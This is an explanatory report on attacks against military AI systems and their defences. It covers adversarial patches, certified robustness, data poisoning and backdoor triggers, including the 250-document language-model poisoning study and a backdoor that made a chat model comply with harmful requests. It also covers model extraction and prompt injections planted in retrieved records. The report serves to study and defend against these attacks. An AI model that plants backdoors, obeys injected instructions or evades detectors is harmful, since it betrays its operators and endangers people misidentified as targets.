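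Adversarial training protects mostly against the kind of change used in training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a person detector that other researchers had trained against small pixel changes. Under one attack of that kind, its average precision was 93%, compared with 12% for an ordinary version. Under a simulated patch on a T-shirt, the figures were 10% and 9% respectively.

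### A vote over noisy copies

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does offer a proof, for a limited set of changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, and return the category that the classifier chooses most often. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No change smaller than the radius R can alter the result of the vote:

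R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning category's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "launcher", leaving at most 10% for any other label. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of size 0.5 can reduce the "launcher" share of the votes to 61% at worst, because Φ(1.28 − 0.5/0.5) = 0.61, while a change of size 0.64 might produce a tie.

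The classifier has to recognise objects through the noise, so a larger radius costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Radius | Correct, with the radius guaranteed | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee is also slow to compute. Estimating the vote shares precisely required 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took 110 seconds per image. At that speed, certifying every frame of one drone's video at 30 frames a second would take 3,300 graphics processors. Newer methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times, and *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares.

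A plain vote over 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. If analysts see only positive matches, they will miss a launcher when the system abstains, just as they would if it misclassified the launcher.

A printed patch is far outside these radii. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The two-metre decal seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel covers about 36 by 36 pixels. If it changes each pixel's brightness by half the range from black to white, the total change is 0.5 × 36 = 18. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot be much more than 4σ, so a guarantee against the decal would require noise of about 4.5 times the whole brightness range, which would make any launcher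 unrecognisable. A guarantee against patches needs a method that limits how much any small area of the image can influence the answer.

Even faint changes can exceed the radius if they cover the whole picture. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3.0 allows every value to change by only about two brightness steps, a quarter of what the radar attack allowed. The guarantee can also apply to a wrong answer. If the classifier labels a bus a launcher, smoothing can guarantee that the label will stay the same under small changes.

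### How many defences failed in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. The developers of each defence claimed that it resisted attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, and of these, six failed completely and one partly.

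The three-feature launcher classifier shows how such a defence can fail. Suppose its developers round every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing z. A tiny change to a feature now usually has no effect on z, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. But changing all three features by 0.1 still lowers z from 1.0 to −0.2, and the classifier still gets it wrong. To find these changes, the attacker only needs to ignore the rounding when working out which way to move each feature, then test the result on the complete system.

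Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick against filters that block the gradient. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. On small colour photographs, their attacks reduced most of the defences they broke to an accuracy between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, which did not rely on a useless gradient, kept an accuracy of 47%, the best result on those photographs. An ordinary network classifies 95% of them correctly when not under attack.

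They also listed signs that a test was too weak. One is that a ten-step attack with full knowledge of the model does worse than a one-step attack, or than an attack by someone who can't see the parameters. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, when the attacker could replace the whole picture. In that case the attack is at fault, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. A defender has to show that no attack works, which is harder than finding one that does.

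Testers therefore now begin a serious evaluation with a threat model and assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They design several attacks specifically against that defence, because attacks designed for an undefended model are a much easier test, and they report the worst result.

### Blurring the patch

The spectral defence that Zhang, Chang and colleagues developed uses the fact that most adversarial patches have unusually strong contrast. It compares neighbouring pixels at several scales, a calculation known as a wavelet transform. For a two-by-two block with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, one of the comparisons is

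(b + d − a − c) / 2

A patch of stripes with values 0.9 and 0.1 gives −0.8, while a smooth road might give −0.02. The filter combines three such comparisons, averages the result over nearby blocks, and blurs the area if the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the process with larger blocks.

An attacker who knows this can print a low-contrast pattern. Such a pattern changes the pixels less, so it is closer to the changes that adversarial training covers. The researchers therefore combined the two defences. They tested each version on photographs of people with simulated patches, against an attacker who knew the detector and the defence.

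| Person detector (Faster R-CNN) | Average precision under the patch attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 55.5% |
| Filter only | 58.8% |
| Both | 88.0% |

The combination scored 96.1% on unaltered photographs, about the same as the undefended detector. Of three attacks aimed at the filter, the first two left the filter-only detector at about 72%, and the third, which restricted the pattern's contrast, lowered its score to 58.8%. If the researchers had stopped after two attacks, they would have overstated the filter-only detector's score under attack by about 13 points, and an outsider might find an attack that lowers it further.

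The filter also raised the average precision of a newer detector, RF-DETR, from 72.7% to 89.2% under the same patch attack, without adversarial training. This result covers only one kind of patch and only the detection of people. With Faster R-CNN, the combined defence did less well against patterns that covered more of the body, scoring 62.0% for the patch on a T-shirt and 54.6% for clothing limited to four camouflage colours. The camouflage result is probably more relevant to an army, since uniforms and vehicles already have such patterns.

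In a small physical test, the researchers used videos of actors wearing clothes printed with one of two designs. The undefended detector almost always failed, with average precision of 0.2% for one design and 5.9% for the other. The combined defence reached 100% for both, while adversarial training alone reached 99% and 100%. But the clothes' designers had optimised them against the undefended detector, so the test did not include an attack designed to defeat the defence.

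These results may not carry over to aerial images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 4.5-metre car is 15 pixels long, and the filter's largest blocks are 8 pixels wide, so the filter could blur much of the car along with the pattern. To avoid losing small objects, the system runs the detector on the unfiltered picture and on three filtered versions, then keeps every distinct box it finds. This reduces the speed on the graphics card used in the tests from 44 images a second to 18.

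Keeping every box makes sense when the attacker wants to hide something, but it is a weakness when he wants a bus to look like a launcher, because a false box in the unfiltered version stays in the final result. An army could require a box to appear in several versions, but a real launcher would then be easier to hide. The researchers tested the filter against patches designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, and it blocked most of them, but the model in that test classified whole photographs and did not have to combine boxes.

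### Flagging suspicious images

Another approach warns that somebody may have tampered with an image, without changing it. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) trains one network to recognise several kinds of attack. It also makes ten slightly different versions of each image, for example by flipping it or changing its brightness, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The answer tends to change more for images that an attacker has altered. Given one altered and one unaltered image chosen at random, the system gives the altered one the higher suspicion score about 92% of the time.

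The first stage catches 89.6% of altered images and wrongly rejects 3.8% of unaltered ones. The final test set had five altered images for every unaltered one, but altered images would be much rarer in most surveillance footage. If an enemy has altered one image in 1,000, then among a million images the first stage would catch 896 of the 1,000 altered ones and wrongly flag about 38,000 unaltered ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

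The tests used small images without printed patches, and none of the attacks was designed to fool the warning system as well as the classifier. Earlier warning systems did badly against attacks designed to fool both. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a new attack. In the basic method, the attacker adds the suspicion score to the quantity being minimised and looks for an image that gets both a wrong label and a low score.

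### A second sensor

A printed colour pattern on a vehicle's roof doesn't necessarily change the vehicle's heat or shape, so armies can compare camera images with readings from a thermal sensor, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The test drone in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, carries colour and thermal cameras, and the programme's ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the attacking team to consider effects on multiple sensors.

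The benefit of a second sensor depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' results. Suppose a pattern meant to hide a launcher fools the colour camera half the time, as does a pattern meant to make a bus look like a launcher. The thermal system misses 10% of launchers and mistakes 5% of buses for launchers, and its errors are independent of the camera's.

| Rule for flagging a vehicle | Launcher escapes | Bus flagged as a launcher |
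|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 50% | 50% |
| Either sensor reports a launcher | 5% | 52.5% |
| Both sensors report a launcher | 55% | 2.5% |

The "either" rule protects the army from hidden launchers and the "both" rule protects the passengers on the bus, but neither rule protects both groups. A disagreement between the sensors is therefore probably most useful as a reason for an analyst to look again before anybody fires. A system might flag a vehicle for inspection when either sensor reports a launcher, but recommend a strike only when both do.

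The example also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. A thick tarpaulin or a dummy launcher with a heater inside can defeat a colour camera and a thermal one at the same time. Some systems merge both feeds in a single network before making any decision. A strong pattern in the colour image may then outweigh the thermal evidence, and the designers would have to test for this.

### What GARD delivered

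DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. The agency wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

The GARD programme's best-documented products are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a platform for running the same attacks against different defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. According to DARPA (2021), researchers had built the toolbox outside the programme, and GARD developed it further. The programme also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches in real scenes, and a set of "test dummies" for researchers to study, each deliberately simple and based on a common idea for a defence.

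In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). He gave no figures for how well the defences worked. DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the programme was ending.

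GARD made it easier to find out that a defence doesn't work, which was badly needed after 2018, but it did not settle how safe deployed systems are. *SABER*, DARPA's page for the later programme with the test drone, says the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", partly because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The programme pays for field tests, some under a two-year, $4 million contract that Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced in May.

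### What a defender can promise

A developer could honestly make a claim tied to a stated threat model, such as this one with invented numbers: "In our tests, with these cameras and from these heights, an attacker who knew our detector and our filter, and who could put one printed pattern on a vehicle's roof, reduced the detection rate from 95% to no less than 80%." An officer can compare this claim with what the enemy can do, and another team can try to disprove it.

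Such a defence makes an attack harder, because the attacker may need a copy of the software, a larger pattern, or a way to fool the thermal camera as well. Keeping the training data secret and blocking outside queries also help, and the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) predicts that the US Air Force will depend on such measures. The attacker may then find it easier to hide the target in a barn or under a tarpaulin, so the defender benefits only if other sensors or patrols can deal with that kind of concealment.

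Any assurance that a defence works also has to be renewed. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that favours continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. In war, an enemy who shoots down a drone and recovers its software may also learn everything the designers hoped to hide. In tests by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, an attacker who learned about the filter reduced the average precision of the filter-only detector from 84% to 59%. With adversarial training added, it fell only from 93% to 88%. An army choosing between the two should compare how they perform against an attacker who knows about the filter.

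## Corrupted training data, stolen models and commercial suppliers

A printed pattern has to fool a detector as a drone flies over, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant errors months earlier, and one who obtains the finished model can study it for as long as he likes. Both threats matter more now that armed forces use general-purpose language models, which companies train largely on text from the public web.

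In the crudest form of data poisoning, an attacker swaps training labels at random. This makes the model worse at everything, so an ordinary accuracy test will usually reveal it. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, which makes it harder to find.

### How fifty pictures can plant a backdoor

Suppose developers have 10,000 pictures of vehicles, 1,000 of which show launchers. One employee of the firm that labels the pictures works for the enemy. He takes 50 of the launcher pictures, adds a small orange triangle to the roof of each launcher, and labels the pictures "other vehicle". He never touches the model and doesn't need to know how it works.

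Early in training, the model learns what launchers look like and gives these 50 pictures a "launcher" score of about 0.95. They are labeled as not showing launchers, so each has a loss of about 3.0. If the other 9,950 pictures have an average loss of 0.1, the altered ones make up 0.5% of the collection but 13% of the total loss. The model can most easily reduce the loss on the altered pictures by treating the triangle as strong evidence against a launcher. No other picture contains a triangle, so nothing in the data contradicts this.

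In the three-feature launcher classifier, the backdoor is one extra term:

z = 4a − 3b + 5c − 3 − 6m

Here m is 1 if the roof has a triangle and 0 if it doesn't. Without a triangle, the launcher with features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 still gets z = 1.0 and a score of 0.73. Adding one lowers z to −5.0 and the score to below 0.01.

A test of two full-size detectors, one clean and one with the backdoor, might go like this:

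| Test pictures | Clean detector flags | Backdoored detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary launchers | 90 | 90 |
| 900 other vehicles | 45 | 45 |
| 100 launchers with a triangle | 90 | 2 |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the first two rows, on which both detectors score 94.5%. The result can be even more misleading if the developers hold back a random tenth of the poisoned collection for testing. The test set will then contain about five altered pictures with their false labels. The backdoored detector will classify all five as "other vehicle", and the test will count those answers as correct.

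A backdoor can also cause false positives. If the insider puts the triangle on 50 pictures of buses and labels them "launcher", the enemy can later put the triangle on a real bus to draw a strike on it.

An opponent may not need an insider to corrupt the data. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) argues that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. If a system scores phone records, informers could corrupt the labels by naming the wrong men, and fighters could corrupt the records by giving their old phones to shopkeepers.

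### The experiment with 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the size of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because the same percentage of a larger collection is more text. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words or pieces of words, to teach the model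 to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

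They found a similar pattern with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), made a chat model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

A backdoor may survive further training on clean data because that data doesn't contain the trigger. Another million pictures of vehicles without triangles, for example, wouldn't teach the model to ignore the triangle. This explanation is incomplete, because the German backdoor did weaken slowly when the researchers continued training on clean text.

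An attacker could probably get 250 documents onto the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one well-known training dataset. That is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to corrupt their largest model.

But gibberish is of little use to an enemy who wants a model to rank one building higher on a target list. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and they say previous findings on this are inconclusive. More complicated behaviour might also require more examples. The experiment shows that a small number of examples can poison a very large model, but it does not show that anyone can make a finished product give subtly wrong military advice.

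It also included no image classifiers. The lesson for developers of those classifiers is to ask how many poisoned examples an attacker could insert, and not to assume that a small percentage is safe. If 250 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a model trained on the 800,000 frames used for Hanwha's missile, they would be 0.03% of the total. The real number could be 50 or 5,000, depending on how conspicuous the trigger is and how the developers train the model.

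Access to the training data probably matters more than the number of examples an attacker must corrupt. An army's drone footage comes from its own aircraft, so an enemy would have to recruit a labeller, break into the files or stage scenes for the drone to film, whereas anyone can put a document on the web. It might be easier to plant a backdoor in the network that developers start with, because they often take one that someone else trained on public photographs and adapt it to aerial images. The buyer would have to test whether the backdoor survives that adaptation.

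### Screening the data and searching for triggers

The 50 altered pictures still look like launchers apart from the triangle, so a program can look for labels that don't fit the content. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, built such a check for a system that protects computer networks. A language model there classifies new traffic after looking up similar past records, and the attacker relabels records of attacks as harmless. The check places similar records close together in an abstract space and measures each record's distance from the centre of every category:

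penalty = (distance to stated category − distance to nearest category) / distance to stated category

If a picture labelled "other vehicle" lies 5 units from the centre of that category and 2 from the centre of the launcher category, its penalty is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A correctly labelled launcher would normally get 0.

The checks restored the system's normal performance when 1% of the records were poisoned, but only 57% of it when 30% were. The system was poor to begin with, scoring 0.27 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate, compared with 0.68 for a conventional classifier on the same test. The poisoned records were also in a database that the model consulted, not in its training data. These figures therefore support the principle of screening data but don't predict how well an army's screening would work.

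A small collection is much easier to screen. A check that catches 90% of altered items and wrongly flags 2% of good ones would flag 45 altered and 199 good pictures among the 10,000 vehicle pictures, which one person could look through in an afternoon. The largest model in the 2025 experiment trained on text equal to about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. The same check would wrongly flag about 3 million of those, too many for anyone to read. The developers could delete every flagged document unread and lose only about 2% of their text, but an attacker who expects that can post 2,500 poisoned documents instead of 250, so that about 250 get past the check.

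He can also avoid false labels. If he puts the triangle only on buses and labels them correctly as "other vehicle", the check finds no mismatch. But the model already classifies those buses correctly, with a loss of perhaps 0.05 each, so training on them does little to make it rely on the triangle. He would probably need many more pictures or a subtler alteration.

Checking where training data came from can reveal tampering that inspecting the data misses. An army can record which aircraft took each picture, who labelled it, and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A fingerprint taken on the day of the flight would reveal the pasted triangles. A second labeller from another firm might catch a false label on an unedited picture, which the fingerprint would miss.

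Testers can still examine the finished model if the data have passed these checks or the buyer never sees the data. One method uses the same calculation that produces an adversarial patch. For each category, a program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign most pictures to it. If a tiny triangle turns nearly everything into "other vehicle", while the opposite change takes a pattern covering half the roof, the testers have reason to be suspicious.

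Finding a small patch that fools the model doesn't prove that anybody planted it, because clean models can also be vulnerable to such patches. The search can also miss other kinds of trigger, such as a particular combination of vehicles parked side by side. Guessing triggers is unlikely to help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would probably have noticed nothing. A dishonest supplier who controls all of the training could also make the trigger depend on a secret key, as a digital signature does. Testers without the key would have practically no chance of finding the trigger by trial and error.

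The same researchers point out that the defender has one advantage. The attacker has to choose his poisoned examples first, and the defender can then study the data and the model with whatever methods exist by then.

### What a stolen model gives away

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes three ways to take information out of a model. An attacker can copy the model's behaviour (model extraction), find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), or recover the training data (model inversion). All three can work using only the model's answers, without breaking into the computer that holds it.

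Extraction is easiest to see with the original three-feature launcher classifier. Suppose an enemy can enter any values he likes for the three features and read the score p. He converts each score back into the raw number z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Features a, b, c | Score | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.047 | −3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0025 | −6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.881 | 2 |

The first row gives the constant, −3. Subtracting it from the other rows gives the weights 4, −3 and 5, so four queries reveal the whole model. A network with millions of parameters can't be recovered so easily, so the attacker submits many pictures of his own, records the answers and trains a substitute on them. If the system returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", he learns less from each query and needs more of them.

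An enemy can't normally test pictures on an army's detector, but one who captures a drone with the detector on board may be able to read the model's parameters directly. If the parameters are encrypted but the drone still runs, the enemy can hold pictures in front of its camera for days and learn which vehicles the detector has categories for, how much of a launcher a net must cover to hide it, and which patterns fool the detector. The army can keep the detector on the ground and send it the drone's video by radio, though the enemy may jam the link. It can also replace the model after every loss, but this helps only if the new model doesn't share the old one's weaknesses.

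A system that scores phone records probably sits in a guarded building, but the people it scores see some of its results in the form of raids and strikes. An armed group that notices its men being hit soon after they change phones may work out that changing phones raises the score. Learning this way is slow, and people die in the process.

Membership inference works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on than on new ones. Suppose the loss is below 0.05 for 60% of the records in the training data and for 10% of other records. A loss below 0.05 then multiplies by 6 the odds that a record was in the training data. If an armed group has stolen such a model and thinks each of its commanders had an even chance of being in the data, a low loss raises that chance to 86%. The group could then move the commanders whom the army had probably identified. For someone with a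 prior chance of one in 77, a low loss raises the chance to only 7%.

What a man's presence in the training data reveals depends on how the army built the model. If the army trained it on the records of nearly everyone in the territory, as Lavender's reported method might require, the group would learn nothing from finding his record there. It would have to test whether the model had learned to treat him as a confirmed militant.

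How much training data an attacker can recover from a model depends largely on what the model produces. A vehicle detector's boxes and scores reveal little about any one training picture, but a language model fine-tuned on intelligence reports might reproduce an informant's name or a surveillance location. Language models most readily memorise passages that appear many times in the training data or look unlike the rest of it.

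Deleting a record afterwards can make matters worse. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed deleted records from the updates meant to remove them. In the same way, someone who knows that the average age of ten people is 40, and that it drops to 38 when one person leaves, can work out that the person who left is 58.

### The language models in Maven

Claude was the first commercial language model of its class on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts use language models in Maven to ask questions in ordinary English, interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software.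 An official at the US mapping and imagery agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In these accounts, the language model works from detections and documents, so it can repeat their errors and add its own.

Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Washington Post report that Maven produced coordinates for strikes in Iran. The description does not separate Claude's part from that of Maven's other software.

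The evidence about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is more confusing. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn court statement that a government version of Grok supported targeting and intelligence work in Maven. The Debrief (2026) quotes him as writing that Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and as crediting Grok for the efficiency. The quoted passages don't explain what Grok did. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War, says government lawyers submitted the statement to protect an xAI data centre from a pollution lawsuit, which gave them a reason to make Grok sound indispensable.

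Stanley's earlier remarks are hard to reconcile with the statement. On 17 March, more than two weeks into the war, he said it would take over a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also said the department had relied on a single AI vendor. If the 96 hours were the opening days of the war, Claude probably handled most of the language-model tasks. Grok may have been added later in the campaign.

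By September, Michael was saying that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago", that users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, and that month a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

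Pentagon staff can use Google's Gemini through a general portal, to which ChatGPT and Grok were added in August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Their use of the portal is not evidence that these models are used in targeting. Google has also agreed to supply classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of the new suppliers' models would reach Maven.

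### The case for keeping commercial models out

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wrote *Mind the Gap* with Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal. They object that governments have concentrated on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies already use it to watch and target people. Limits on computing power, or on publishing a model's parameters, do little about this military use. They argue that the distinctive thing about an AI system is its training data, and that commercial models are trained on personal information that companies have scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Armies can use this information to find people, much as advertisers use it to find customers. No method reliably removes personal information from a model or prevents an attacker from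 extracting it.

Khlaaf and colleagues' second argument is that commercial models create security risks for military systems. Military engineering requires traceability, a record of every component from its origin onwards. The developer of a commercial model can't fully document the web pages it learned from or the many workers who rated its answers, and an enemy could corrupt either. An enemy can also practise attacks on the public version before attacking the military one. They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

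The argument about personal data is the weaker of the two. The paper's main examples of the harm are Gospel and Lavender, which it acknowledges are not general-purpose models. An intelligence service that intercepts phone calls has little need for personal data memorised by a chatbot, although a poorer armed group might. The paper gives a better example, in which people fed the results of a face-search service into a language model to infer a stranger's name and job. The model was useful because it could connect scattered records, and removing personal data from its training would not remove that ability.

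The security argument has held up better. The 2025 poisoning experiment supports it, within the limits of what it tested. But the claim that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models goes too far, because attacks transfer very unevenly, at least between image classifiers.

Language models can also be attacked in a way that a tank detector can't, because they can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Apurba and colleagues planted such instructions in the records their system looked up. These changed the model's answer 35–55% of the time when it read a single record, but only 0.6–2.4% of the time when it read several together. One of Maven's tools lets staff run tasks on documents they upload, so a file from a captured laptop or a public post could carry a planted instruction. Giving the model several records at once seems a simple precaution,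 provided the enemy didn't write all of them.

Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could still leak data through its answers.

Commercial models may be better tested and cheaper to update than anything an army would build for itself. Millions of people use them, so common faults come to light quickly. But very few of those people check target lists, and none is likely to stumble on a secret trigger. The military version may also behave differently from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An officer could learn little about such a tool from what the public version of ChatGPT declines to do.

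The Pentagon's switch from Claude is the best available test of the claim about updating. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the switch was complete and had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His company sells the platform, so he has an interest in making its parts look interchangeable. In February an official conceded that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Scientific American described a slow process in which staff must remove each integration piece by piece and any replacement must pass strict security reviews. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in October, eight months after blacklisting the company and about two months later than planned, according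 to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report. The switch was probably still faster than training a comparable model from scratch. But each model fails in its own way, so what operators learned about Claude's mistakes may not help them with Grok's.

Michael proposes that the Pentagon use several suppliers, so that it isn't left relying on a model that falls behind. Using several models could also improve security if staff compared their answers and investigated disagreements. But this protection is limited because competing companies train on much of the same web data. If 250 poisoned documents on popular sites got into all of their training sets, the models could all give the same wrong answer.

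## Face recognition and the people under surveillance

Police forces, armies and border agencies also buy commercial face recognition software, which can link a stranger's photograph to a name. The best products are extremely accurate on good photographs, but American police have arrested the wrong person after a face search in at least 15 known cases. Accuracy is also dangerous, because agencies can use the software to identify everyone who attended a protest, not only to find a murderer in a crowd.

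### How a face becomes a list of numbers

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about NIST's tests of face recognition software, describes how the software usually works. It finds the face in a picture, straightens it, and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates.

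Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a man's stored photograph has the template (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). One common method compares two templates by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A new picture of him, with the template (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger's picture, with the template (0.0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0.36. At a threshold of 0.9, the software accepts the new picture of the man and rejects the stranger's.

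Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 93 out of 100 does not mean a 93% chance that the system has found the right person.

A passport gate compares a traveller with one photo, while a police search compares one picture with a gallery, a database that may hold millions of faces. Some systems return only the people who score above a threshold, which may be nobody. Others return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar people, however low their scores are. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all eight are innocent, and even if he is, at least seven usually are. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, quotes a former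 Detroit police chief, James Craig, as saying that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. He may have been referring to searches that return a fixed number of candidates.

### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

The false match rate is the chance that two different people score above the threshold when the software compares them. If the person in the picture is not in a gallery of N people, then

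expected false matches = N × false match rate

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and uses software with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false alarms a day. If a real cheat comes once a week, only one alarm in 36 is correct, even if the software never misses him.

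The same software does much worse on a national database.

| Gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a passport check) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 350,000 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

To reduce the chance of a false match to one in 1,000 in a search of the largest gallery, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion per comparison. Operators usually raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which makes them miss more of the people they are looking for. Some newer algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery and keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant, so the formula does not apply to them.

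### What NIST's tests show

Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. The algorithms ranked him first, with high scores, even when the search photograph was in shadow or in full profile. He thinks a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the gallery if the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable.

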